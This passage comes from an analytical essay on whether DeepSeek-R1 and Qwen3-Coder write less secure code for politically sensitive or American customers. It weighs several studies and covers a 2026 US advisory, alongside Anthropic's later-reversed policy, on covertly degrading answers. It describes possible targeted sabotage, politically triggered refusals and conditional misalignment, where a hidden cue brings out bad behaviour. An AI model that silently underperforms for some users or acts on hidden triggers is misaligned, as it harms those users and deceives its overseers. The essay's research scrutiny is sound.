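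A baseline of 85% leaves little room for a trigger to make things worse. The change in odds that raises 19% to 27.2% would raise 85% only to about 90%. The static-analysis version was also rather small. Even with 282 programs for each condition, the usual significance test would miss a real eight-point gap about a third of the time. The failed replication is therefore evidence against a large and robust effect, but it could have missed a modest one.

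### Related tests since then

Nobody appears to have published a successful repeat of CrowdStrike's experiment on R1. In *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, Booz Allen and Luria (2026) report similar effects in another Chinese model, Qwen3-Coder.

*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026), the closest later work on R1, tested whether naming an industry changes the security of code. It gave seven models, including R1, nine tasks set in eight sectors such as energy, defence and nuclear power. Scanners flagged 14.0% of programs from neutral prompts and 11.4% from industry prompts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No single sector differed significantly from the neutral prompts, with or without a correction for multiple comparisons. This gives some reason to think that an industrial setting alone has little effect, though the study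 didn't test political words.

In Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran's study, R1 returned code for only 43% of the prompts, and the scanners flagged six of its 327 programs, or 1.8%. The two researchers also read 90 programs from the categories where the scanners had found nothing, and 24 were vulnerable. Three teams have now put R1's ordinary rate of insecure code at 1.8%, 19% and about 85%. Because the choice of tasks and graders can change the result this much, an eight-point difference needs a very careful experiment to support it.

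*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) tests two American models while varying the user's demographic description. In code from one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, a scanner found 48 security issues with a neutral user and between 34 and 71 with the personas. Despite this spread, the study found no systematic pattern by persona in either model.

### Sabotage

The most alarming explanation is that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage certain customers, perhaps on government orders. CrowdStrike's senior vice president Adam Meyers and other experts told the Washington Post in September that this was possible. By November CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its models specifically to write insecure code.

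That judgement seems right, since this would be poor sabotage. Nearly three quarters of the programs for the Tibetan control system had no serious flaw by CrowdStrike's test. Where there were flaws, attackers other than the Chinese state could exploit them too. Frequent refusals would send Falun Gong's programmers to another tool, and DeepSeek had released the model for anyone to examine. Still, no one outside the company has seen how it trained R1, and a clumsy or half-hearted attempt is possible.

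### China's content rules and emergent misalignment

A more ordinary starting point is China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" (Article 4.1). According to CrowdStrike's summary, the rules also ban content that might encourage people to overthrow the government, threaten the country's security or weaken its unity, and they require providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the 2017 Cybersecurity Law and 2020 rules on online content require filtering and penalise companies that don't filter. Companies comply partly through training and partly through filters on their online services.

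None of the provisions CrowdStrike cites calls for bad code, but training a model to treat Falun Gong and Uyghur activism as dangerous subjects might affect more than its answers about politics. CrowdStrike suggests that R1 learned to associate these terms with negative characteristics, and that this made it "behave negatively" when it wrote programs. CrowdStrike describes this as a possible case of emergent misalignment.

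CrowdStrike proposes that political training unintentionally led DeepSeek-R1 to write insecure code. In the original experiments on emergent misalignment, the insecure code came first. Researchers trained models to write it, and the models began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that this kind of bad behaviour can stay hidden until a prompt contains the right cue. The researchers trained models on a mixture of normal recipes and fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. One of these models gave no harmful answers to a set of ordinary questions, so it would have passed standard safety tests. But when a user said he was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when he said he was bored on a road trip.

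This makes CrowdStrike's idea more plausible, since an association with a subject can affect behaviour that the training never covered. But the fish recipes were deliberately harmful, and it is unclear whether training a model to repeat the government's line on Tibet would have a similar effect. The direct test would compare R1 with a version that never had the political training. Outsiders do not have one, but they can try to remove the training afterwards, as Luria's company, Hirundo, says it did with Qwen3-Coder.

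### Simpler explanations

The Post's experts also suggested that R1 might have learned from worse examples, since programming projects from Tibet or Xinjiang could be of lower quality than American ones. Tom's Hardware notes that the most secure code in the test was for American customers, which fits this idea, though it also wondered whether DeepSeek was trying harder to win the American market. Neither theory accounts well for the Islamic State figure. It is also doubtful that many projects in the training data are labeled as coming from Tibet.

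R1 may write weaker code because it gets distracted. If it spends part of its reasoning on whether to help Falun Gong, it has less left for checking the program. An equally strange but politically harmless customer would then weaken the code as much. CrowdStrike's list includes several harmless customers, such as a retailer and a carmaker, but the company did not publish their rates, and none of them is as likely to make a model consider whether to help.

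Finally, there may be little or nothing to explain. The Tibet figure alone could be due to chance or a biased judge. The refusals and the Islamic State result are harder to dismiss, and they make it more believable that R1's associations with a group affect its work. On the published evidence, a small unintended effect seems more likely than sabotage, and it remains quite possible that there is no effect on code for Tibet.

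### Reactions

CrowdStrike concluded that the triggers would not always make R1 write insecure code, that other models might have triggers of their own, and that companies should test a coding assistant in the setting where they plan to use it.

Others drew stronger conclusions from the numbers. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* presented them as a sign of how far DeepSeek "is designed to suppress politically sensitive inputs". Uren quotes Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, as saying the research showed that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security". The study contains no evidence that the party had anything to do with the flawed code.

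DeepSeek had not answered the Washington Post when the first figures appeared, and it did not respond to Fu's request for comment in December 2025. The Chinese government defended the company in October 2026, after the United States barred federal civilian agencies from using DeepSeek's products (SecurityWeek, *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems*, 2026).

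## Qwen3-Coder: tests of whether it writes weaker code for American customers

CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 mainly with the names of groups that the Chinese government treats as enemies. Few programmers work for such groups. In 2026, two companies reported that Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba, also writes less secure code for American companies and agencies, which employ far more programmers. Even a small effect could matter, since many Western products depend on Alibaba's models. Luria, whose company Hirundo ran one of the two studies, cites Airbnb's customer service and an in-house model at Thomson Reuters as examples.

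### Booz Allen's five models

Booz Allen Hamilton is a large American contractor that sells technology services to the government. Its staff said in a webinar, published with the firm's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, that they had noticed odd results when a commercial customer asked them to try out a Chinese model for programming. In May 2026 the firm compared Qwen3-Coder with three other Chinese models (MiniMax M2.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) describes more than 2,800 trials, which produced about 460,000 lines of code.

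As in CrowdStrike's study, the researchers kept the tasks fixed and added a phrase naming the customer, such as "for a United States federal agency", to the system prompt. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* lists 26 of these phrases and eight tasks. The model had to write a new program in four tasks (a payment page, a website with user accounts, an internal admin console and a login system), add a feature to existing software in three, and find security flaws in one.

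Naming a federal agency changed the models' vulnerability scores as follows:

- Qwen3-Coder: up 130%
- MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro: one up 20%, the other up 5%
- Kimi K2.5: no change
- Claude Opus 4.6: down 18%

Qwen3-Coder's score was therefore 2.3 times as high for the agency as for an unnamed customer. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that Kimi had the lowest score of all five models, below Claude's. By this measure, a Chinese model can evidently write code for the American government that is as secure as an American model's.

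Booz Allen found no backdoors in the code and conceded that "we do not have proof that code flaws are intentionally introduced". Justin Page, who leads its security research team, compared the programs to a castle wall with no secret gate but weak mortar. The flaws were familiar ones, such as poor cryptography and database queries into which an attacker could insert commands.

### What the score measured

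The 130% increase is hard to interpret. Booz Allen's staff said they had combined static analysis, a review by a language model and a search for known bad patterns, but the firm has not explained how it weighted the three or whether a serious flaw counted for more than a trivial one.

Program length could also affect the result. Booz Allen refers at one point to Kimi's "vulnerability density", which would normally mean flaws per line of code. Its staff said in the webinar that Claude wrote much more code when the customer was a federal agency. If the score counts flaws per line, Claude's score could have improved because it wrote longer programs with the same number of flaws.

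Booz Allen reports a total of 3,389 runs in the appendix but scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, or about 200 per model across all customers and tasks. It attributes the difference to refusals, but refusals can't explain all of it. The models would have had to refuse 70% of the time, and in the firm's own test of politically sensitive requests, the five models' refusal rates averaged 35%.

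Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times. The federal agency comparison had at most 60 programs per model for each customer if it used all four tasks that asked for a new program, or at most 15 if it used only the admin console. The firm did not publish the counts or a margin of error.

Page also said that when the testing software spots a possible difference, it runs more trials than planned to make sure the finding is statistically significant. This is sensible if the new trials are analyzed separately. But if the researchers pool them with the earlier ones and stop once the total looks significant, they will mistake chance for a real effect more often than the usual tests allow for.

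Booz Allen has not published the most useful comparisons. It also ran the tasks with a Chinese central government agency, a local restaurant and a hobby photographer, among others, as the customer, but published no vulnerability scores for them. If Qwen3-Coder wrote equally poor code for the Chinese agency, the problem would be with government work in general and unrelated to America. A second set of prompts described the user as an engineer at an American defence contractor or at a Chinese company, with matching paragraphs about security standards. Comparing the two would be a fair test of nationality, but the firm has not published that comparison either.

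It also did not publish results for the audit task, in which the models had to find ten flaws the researchers had planted in a program of about 700 lines. This task would have been the easiest to score objectively, because the researchers knew the right answers.

### Refusals and political reasoning

Booz Allen also asked the models to help American agencies with work that Beijing would oppose, such as a tool for detecting Chinese hackers. MiniMax refused 80% of the time, Qwen3-Coder 54%, Kimi 32%, DeepSeek 8% and Claude 2%. Most of the requests had a matching version about Russia, to check whether a model refused military or intelligence work in general.

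Booz Allen's appendix states that every Chinese model always refused the China version and accepted the Russia version, which is inconsistent with DeepSeek's refusal rate of 8%. Two of the eleven China-related requests, an app for whistleblowers and a messaging service for Uyghurs abroad, also had no Russia version. The high refusal rates for MiniMax and Qwen3-Coder still suggest real political restrictions, but a customer can see a refusal and switch to another model.

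The models' written reasoning gives a better clue to why code might get worse. Page said that when some models learned a routine job was for a federal agency, they spent 70 to 150 lines debating what Chinese policy allowed and then wrote poorer code. In one Booz Allen example, MiniMax considered refusing to write missile-tracking software because of a rule against military work. It went ahead, but the program relied on six software components that did not exist. Such debates may distract the models, which was also one of the possible explanations for CrowdStrike's results.

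This example involved a military task, though, so it doesn't show what happens when only the customer changes. The firm captured full reasoning only from DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax, so it has little comparable evidence for Qwen3-Coder, the model with by far the largest increase.

The results also fit poorly with the idea that political training automatically weakens code. MiniMax refused the most requests, but its vulnerability score rose by 20% at most. Kimi cited Chinese law when it refused to help Falun Gong and democracy groups, but its code for the federal agency was no worse than usual. Four models are too few to rule the idea out, but it would not by itself explain why Qwen3-Coder did so much worse than the others.

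### Hirundo's attacks on running apps

In October 2026 Luria published a stricter test. Hirundo itself ran a version of Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion weights, so no outside host could have altered the answers. The test used one task from BaxBench, a public benchmark by the Swiss university ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar. The model had to build a web service where people sign up, log in and store a secret. BaxBench then starts the app and attacks it with ready-made exploits.

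A successful attack is better evidence than a scanner's warning or another model's grade, because it shows that the flaw is real. The customer's name also can't influence an automated attack, though it might have influenced CrowdStrike's judge.

Hirundo generated 190 apps each for "a US defense contractor", "a Chinese defense contractor" and a Hong Kong democracy group. Another 380 apps had neutral prompts, which named either no customer or a local football fan club. An app counted as hackable if at least one attack worked.

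In *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, Uren (2026) reports that about 70% of the American contractor's apps were hackable, compared with 59% of the Chinese contractor's. Luria describes the American app as 19% more likely to be hackable, which is the relative difference (70 / 59 ≈ 1.19). The absolute difference is 11 percentage points.

Uren calls the difference statistically significant. With 190 apps in each group, the z-score is about 2.2, which means chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 40. The true gap could plausibly be from 1 to 21 points.

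CrowdStrike's Tibet result had nearly the same z-score, but it was one of 120 possible comparisons with the plain prompt. Hirundo's four kinds of customer and two kinds of failure allow only 12. A standard correction for 12 comparisons would require a gap of about 14 points. But the American and Chinese contractors are the obvious pair to compare, since their prompts differ by one word. If Hirundo picked this pair before seeing the results, no correction is needed.

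The Hong Kong result concerns one flaw, which let any logged-in user read everybody else's secrets. Luria reports that the democracy group's apps were 28% more likely to have it. This too is a relative figure, so its strength as evidence depends on how common the flaw is in other customers' apps. With groups of 190, a rise from 25% to 32% could easily be chance, while a rise from 50% to 64% would be fairly strong evidence.

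When Hirundo added an instruction to write secure code, the American contractor's apps were 27% more likely to be hackable than those for neutral customers. This is the least certain of the three results, because it uses only 70 apps for the contractor and 140 for the neutral prompts. The gap between the two contractors could have arisen if Qwen3-Coder wrote safer code than usual for the Chinese defence contractor and ordinary code for the American one. But the gap between the American contractor and neutral customers suggests that the Americans got worse code than usual.

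All of these apps came from one task, and many were unfinished. BaxBench's ranking counts only apps that pass every functional test. Hirundo tested every app that ran, because that rule would have excluded most of what such a small model writes. A real customer would have had to repair many of these apps before using them, and the repairs might have fixed or added security flaws.

### Changing the weights

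Hirundo then altered Qwen3-Coder's weights to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and repeated the tests. Luria reports that all three gaps disappeared and that the altered model built working apps as often as the original on ten other tasks. He says this proves for the first time that the weakness is in the weights.

Hirundo ran Qwen3-Coder itself and changed only the customer's name, so any real difference in the code had to come from how the weights responded to that name. CrowdStrike had also run R1 outside DeepSeek's own service, so Hirundo was probably not the first to show that such a difference can come from the weights.

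The evidence is thinner for the more interesting claim, that political training caused the gap. If the difference between the contractors fell from 11 points to zero, with 190 apps in each of the four groups, the fall would have a z-score of only about 1.6. Chance would produce a change at least that large roughly one time in nine. Differences that look large at first also tend to shrink when measured again. However, all three gaps closed together, which supports the claim.

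Hirundo's method seems to change a model's politics. Luria says it cut the share of censored or party-aligned answers from a related model, Qwen3.6, from 89.8% to 2.8% on the company's own benchmark. But any substantial change to the weights might also affect how a model reacts to customers' names. Hirundo compared only the original and the altered model. A third version, altered to a similar degree on an unrelated subject, would have shown whether the political change in particular mattered. The altered model is available for download, so other researchers could run this comparison.

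### Other models and other customers

Two papers from 2026 also varied the user or setting, and neither found a clear effect on security. SecDrift, published in July by Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, compared neutral prompts with prompts that had industrial settings, including defence and government. Six models produced usable code: DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, two of Meta's Llama models, Google's Gemma 3 and Mistral Large 3.

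Qwen3 32B is a general-purpose relative of Qwen3-Coder. Scanners flagged 11% of its programs from neutral prompts, 11% from defence prompts and 13% from government prompts. Each group had 45 programs, so the difference between 11% and 13% is one program. These results are mildly reassuring about the Qwen family, but the prompts described a kind of system, such as a portal for citizens, and did not name an American customer. The study was also too small to detect a gap of a few percentage points in one model.

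Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran's results show why a single task is a weak basis for general claims. Adding an industrial setting lowered the flaw rate from 16% to 1.4% on a task that involved opening files, but raised it from 16% to 19.5% on one that involved running system commands. Some of that is noise, since each 16% baseline rests on 25 programs, and the researchers also changed details of the tasks. Still, someone who tested only one task could have concluded that industrial settings make code safer or more dangerous, depending on the task.

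They also included online shops and online education to check whether any effect was specific to critical industries. Scanners flagged 10.5% of those programs, against 11.4% for the critical industries, so any small effect seems to have come from describing a specific setting of any kind. Booz Allen's restaurant and photographer could have served the same purpose.

The second paper, *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, appeared in September and tested two American models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers described the user as a Brazilian, Indian or Spanish programmer, and varied gender and experience to make 18 personas. They did not test any Chinese models, or any American or government personas.

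Security flaws showed no pattern by persona, but this is weak evidence because the test gave the models few opportunities to introduce them. The tasks were 1,055 competition puzzles, which rarely involve passwords, databases or files. A scanner raised only 40 warnings about more than 20,000 Gemini answers. It raised 916 about roughly 16,000 GPT-OSS programs, but nearly all were low severity.

The personas did affect whether the programs worked. Gemini solved 67.6% of the puzzles for a neutral user and an average of 66.0% for the personas, although only one persona, a junior non-binary programmer from India, did significantly worse after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-OSS did better for the personas, solving an average of 41.2% compared with 36.7% for the neutral user. Part of that gain probably comes from having fewer unfinished answers. GPT-OSS failed to give a usable answer to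 275 puzzles for the neutral user and about 203 for the average persona, and these seem to have counted as wrong.

Irrelevant facts about a user can change a model's work without anyone intending it. Nobody suspects Google, for example, of deliberately giving junior programmers in India worse code. So even a well-supported difference between the code Qwen3-Coder writes for American and Chinese customers would not show that Alibaba intended it.

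### How far to trust the Qwen results

The best reason to take the Qwen findings seriously is that Booz Allen and Luria both report worse code for American customers, using different tasks and tests. The sizes of the effects can't be compared, because one is a composite score that more than doubled and the other is a rise of 11 percentage points in the share of hackable apps. The firms may also have tested different versions of Qwen3-Coder, since Booz Allen does not give the size of the one it used.

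Both companies also have a commercial interest in the results. Booz Allen sells AI evaluation, as Help Net Security notes, and used its findings to call for a ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure. Its staff said in the webinar that the company itself uses only American models. Hirundo sells the kind of alteration that it says fixed Qwen3-Coder. Luria also describes the earlier studies as "early evidence of backdoors", which goes beyond what Booz Allen claimed. None of this makes the measurements wrong, but neither company would have had much reason to publicise a study that found no difference.

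Outside criticism has been limited. A European researcher objected that real programmers don't tell a model whom they work for. In the Booz Allen webinar, Page replied that small firms often do, for instance when they explain that a login page is for a government contract. Page seems right, and companies can also put such details in a system prompt sent with every request. Uren emphasised how bad the code was for everyone, and advised anyone planning to use it to have other checks. Alibaba does not appear to have replied publicly to either study.

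Uren's point also counts against deliberate sabotage. By Hirundo's measure, 59% of the apps for a Chinese defence contractor were hackable, which would be strange if the model were designed to protect China's side. The flaws also wouldn't give China exclusive access, since the attacks that worked came from a public benchmark.

Qwen3-Coder probably writes somewhat less secure code for American defence customers on the one task Hirundo tested. The 130% figure is too poorly documented to indicate much more than the direction of the difference, and nobody has shown why the difference arises. Hirundo's experiment would be fairly easy to repeat, because the benchmark and both versions of the model are public. With about 300 apps per customer, a new test would have a four in five chance of detecting a real 11-point gap. Repeating it on a few dozen other tasks would show whether the problem extends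 beyond an app for storing secrets.

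## The American advice of 2026 to alter answers to suspected Chinese copying

The clearest public example of a government asking AI companies to give some users worse answers without telling them comes from the United States. Nobody has shown that Beijing told DeepSeek or Alibaba to write worse code for anyone. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses six Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. It recommends that American providers quietly change the answers they give to users they suspect of distillation.

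### What the agencies asked for

The six companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies have taken billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that saying the government knew is a much weaker claim than saying it directed the companies.

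The agencies want American companies to watch for suspicious accounts and prompts and to share what they find with other providers, cloud platforms and resellers. They also tell companies to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts", in order to "attenuate the payoffs" to whoever runs the campaigns.

That wording leaves open what the user should be told. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the detailed recommendations advise providers not to tell suspects about the change, because a distiller who knew could work around it, but to inform AI safety researchers and outside evaluators. In *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, an article for the Taiwanese technology outlet DIGITIMES, Hsiao (2026) reports that the advice is also limited to "high-confidence malicious"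 requests.

"Suspected" is a lower standard than "high-confidence", and a provider that acted on suspicion alone would affect many more innocent customers. The agencies only "recommend" these actions, so a company that ignores the advice breaks no rule, although one that sells to the American government may not want to ignore the NSA.

### Copied answers and answers people use

A company that distils a model collects millions of its answers as training examples and doesn't depend on any one of them, so the agencies are trying to make the whole collection less valuable. An ordinary customer, however, may depend on a single answer, copying it straight into a contract or a hospital's software.

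The changes SecureWorld lists would lower the quality of an answer without making it false, and none adds a security flaw. They are much milder than what CrowdStrike and Booz Allen were looking for in Chinese models, though a lower-quality answer is also more likely to contain a mistake.

Altered answers are probably worse for whoever receives them, which would explain why the agencies advise providers to target suspects. If a change could spoil answers for training without making them worse for people, a provider could apply it to everyone and would have little need to pick out suspects. Anthropic said in February that it was working on safeguards of roughly this kind.

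It's also hard to separate copying from ordinary use. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and check its own software. If Anthropic altered its answers to MiniMax, some would become training data, but others might end up in products used by people who had never copied anything.

Resellers make it harder to alter only the distillers' answers. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese companies buy it from intermediaries, which the agencies call "transfer stations". Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A student in Chengdu who used such a service for help with her thesis would be getting round a regional restriction, but she wouldn't be training a model. She could still receive the answers meant for the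 distillers.

### Who might be flagged by mistake

The best public figures on the scale of the copying come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. The company accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

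That is an average of just under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could exceed in a few weeks. The prompts can also look ordinary. Anthropic's example is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with transparent reasoning. The request became suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

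A provider therefore has to judge accounts by their patterns of use, and honest customers can produce some of the same patterns. The agencies suggest looking for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage and for subscriptions with unusually heavy traffic. Paganini (2026), in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, adds round-the-clock activity and shared accounts. He warns that a company with many developers, or a small firm that leaves a software agent running overnight, could set off a false alarm.

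The number of honest customers flagged depends heavily on the standard of proof. Suppose a provider has ten million accounts, 24,000 of them belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of those, or 21,600. If the detector also flags one innocent account in a thousand, it will flag about 10,000 honest customers, nearly a third of all flagged accounts. If it flags only one in 100,000, about 100 honest customers will be affected, but a stricter detector would probably miss more distillers. No provider appears to have published its error rates.

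The Next Web objects that every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and has no way to know. She therefore can't appeal, and may conclude that the model isn't very good.

Silence also makes it harder for the provider to discover its mistakes. When a company openly refuses a request, customers it has wrongly flagged complain, which gives it some idea of how often it is wrong. A customer who gets a mediocre answer may not complain, and if she does, the company may struggle to tell the problem from normal variation, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in the spring of 2026.

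The NSA, CISA and FBI say the distillers run "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". A Chinese laboratory with a team checking its data may therefore discover altered answers long before a small business that the provider flagged by mistake.

The exemption for researchers and evaluators helps those the provider knows about, but an evaluator who wants to see what ordinary customers get has to open an ordinary account. If she then runs a paired-prompt test to check whether the provider alters answers, her hundreds of nearly identical requests will look much like distillation, and the provider could alter her answers in response.

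### What providers have said they do

In its February post, Anthropic listed better detection, information sharing with other companies and the authorities, stricter account verification, and countermeasures that it said would make Claude's output less useful for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". It did not say whether it would tell suspected distillers about them.

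Some of the company's defences were already covert by then or became so soon afterwards. In April, The Hacker News (2026) reported that leaked source code for Claude Code contained hidden controls meant to spoil the training data of competitors who copied the tool's output. It is unclear whether these controls ever made an answer worse for a customer.

Anthropic disclosed a different kind of silent limit on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model. In the system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic said it would make Fable 5 less effective on requests about building frontier AI models. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the blogger Simon Willison quotes the card's statement that these limits would "not be visible to the user".

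In the same passage, Anthropic said that its measures against distillation were visible. The policy it described on copying was therefore the opposite of the one the agencies would recommend three months later. But it had adopted a policy very like theirs towards people who were trying to develop AI.

Anthropic's reasons were partly about safety. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes the card on Anthropic's concern about "accelerating other AI developers" whose systems might be as dangerous as its own and less well protected. Anthropic's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

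Researchers were furious. Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model "in an under the table fashion" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Dean Ball, a former adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it gave much more credibility to the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that customers also worried they had paid for a model that did not do what they expected.

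Anthropic gave way the next day. "We made the wrong tradeoff", a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) for *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. Fable 5 would now visibly hand flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and developers using Claude through its programming interface would receive a reason for any refusal. Anthropic rewrote the system card to match. It said it kept the restrictions themselves partly because foreign adversaries might otherwise use Claude to improve their chips, and that they did not affect the vast majority of programming and machine-learning work.

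This is the best-documented case so far of an AI provider deciding to make some answers worse without telling the people who received them. A company made the decision rather than a state, the limit depended on the task more than the customer, and anyone who read far enough into the system card could learn about it. But a researcher could not have known whether a particular poor answer was deliberate. Earlier that spring, Anthropic had said it never intentionally degraded its models.

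Users can miss even a visible change. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes independent testers whose prompts triggered Fable 5's safeguards. Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answered instead, and Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer. Testers who did not search the logs could have credited Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5.

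Other providers have disclosed less. Google and xAI have also accused Chinese companies of distillation, as the policy analyst Yusuf Mahmood told a congressional committee in April. Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have said publicly since September whether they follow or have ruled out the agencies' advice.

### The case for self-defence

The agencies' main argument for secrecy is that open measures haven't worked. Anthropic says that when it bans one account, another takes its place. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. The NSA, CISA and FBI add that the distillers' software automatically tries another route when a provider blocks one.

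The case of Fable 5 supports their argument. Its system card described visible measures against distillation, yet the agencies say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from it to train Kimi-K3. If so, those measures failed to stop one of the companies they were meant for. This doesn't show that hidden measures would have done better, especially against companies that test for them.

Companies argue that copying is dangerous as well as unfair. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns that a copy can reproduce a model's abilities without its safety measures. Anthropic says foreign militaries and intelligence services could use such copies for cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The Forum says it doesn't want to discourage legitimate uses, including distillation the developer has authorised.

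Providers may not be able to rely on the courts. LawAI, a group of lawyers who work on AI policy, notes that trade secret law protects information only if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A model's ordinary answers are hard to call secret, because anyone with an account can get them. The best counter-argument is that a distiller with thousands of coordinated accounts can learn more than a normal customer could. LawAI thinks the case would be different if distillers could get a model's full private reasoning.

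Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of seeking something close to Claude's private reasoning by prompting Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. But this may produce a plausible reconstruction instead of the private reasoning, so it doesn't clearly solve the companies' legal problem.

The argument for self-defence is strong when the provider knows whom it is dealing with, since a company that opens thousands of accounts under false names has little ground to complain that it didn't get the best answers. It is much weaker for customers who have merely behaved like distillers. A wrongful ban would do some of them more immediate damage than altered answers, because they would lose the service altogether, but they would know about it and could appeal or switch providers.

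The advice also raises the question of who should decide whether to alter answers. A private company that limits its service to protect its business may lose customers if they find out, as Anthropic's quick retreat suggests. When three security agencies recommend the practice to a whole industry, customers have fewer alternatives.

### China's reply

The day after the advisory came out, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that treating it as an attack when Chinese companies do it was a double standard. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext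 to suppress Chinese companies. The Next Web reports that none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

Distillation is common, and the agencies acknowledge that it is a legitimate technique. They object to fraudulent accounts and breaches of terms of use, which the ministry's general defence of distillation does not address.

Chen and Li also write that the advisory offered no evidence, which is partly fair. The advisory names models and dates but does not publish the underlying records, and some of the dates are wrong or at least confused. It says that DeepSeek copied American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after DeepSeek first released R1 in January.

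Anthropic's account is more convincing because the company explains how it made its attributions. Anthropic compared network addresses and payment methods, matched request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Outsiders still cannot check the matches independently.

The ministry reportedly complained about the accusation itself and did not dwell on the altered answers. China could later use the advice about altering answers. If a Chinese agency told Alibaba to quietly give worse answers to foreigners it suspected of breaking the rules, the United States would find it hard to object in principle.

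### Compared with the encryption cases

In the encryption cases, governments owned the supplier, limited what it could export or wrote a standard for its products. Here, private companies control the models and the government can only advise them. But most of these models are hosted, so a provider can treat two customers differently without shipping them different products. To do the same, the CIA and BND needed a factory that made several versions of a machine.

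The advice has narrower intended targets than most of the cryptographic cases. Export-grade encryption was meant for foreigners in general, and Dual_EC_DRBG did not distinguish between users. The American agencies want providers to single out accounts whose activity looks like copying. Who gets the altered answers depends on how accurately providers detect copying, so the answers may reach the wrong people, as export-grade encryption eventually reached Americans.

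A weak cipher let the NSA read a foreign ministry's messages, whereas an altered answer only deprives a competitor of something useful. Exclusivity therefore matters much less here, because a rival intelligence service can't gain access to anything by exploiting a less helpful answer.

The agencies published this advice themselves and explained its purpose. By contrast, Crypto AG's ownership became known only through leaked histories, and the NSA's intentions for Dual_EC_DRBG still have to be inferred. The closest parallel is Lotus Notes, whose maker published its arrangement with the government, though some important customers did not notice. A customer in 2026 can read that the NSA recommends altering some answers and still not know whether the answer on her screen has been altered.

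So far, the advice has mostly led to public argument. No provider appears to have announced that it has adopted the advice, and no customer appears to have shown that she received altered answers because of it. Even if every provider has ignored the advice, it gives legitimate heavy users a reason for doubt. SecureWorld notes that they may now reasonably wonder whether a provider is silently downgrading their answers.

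## What a state would need to weaken a widely used model

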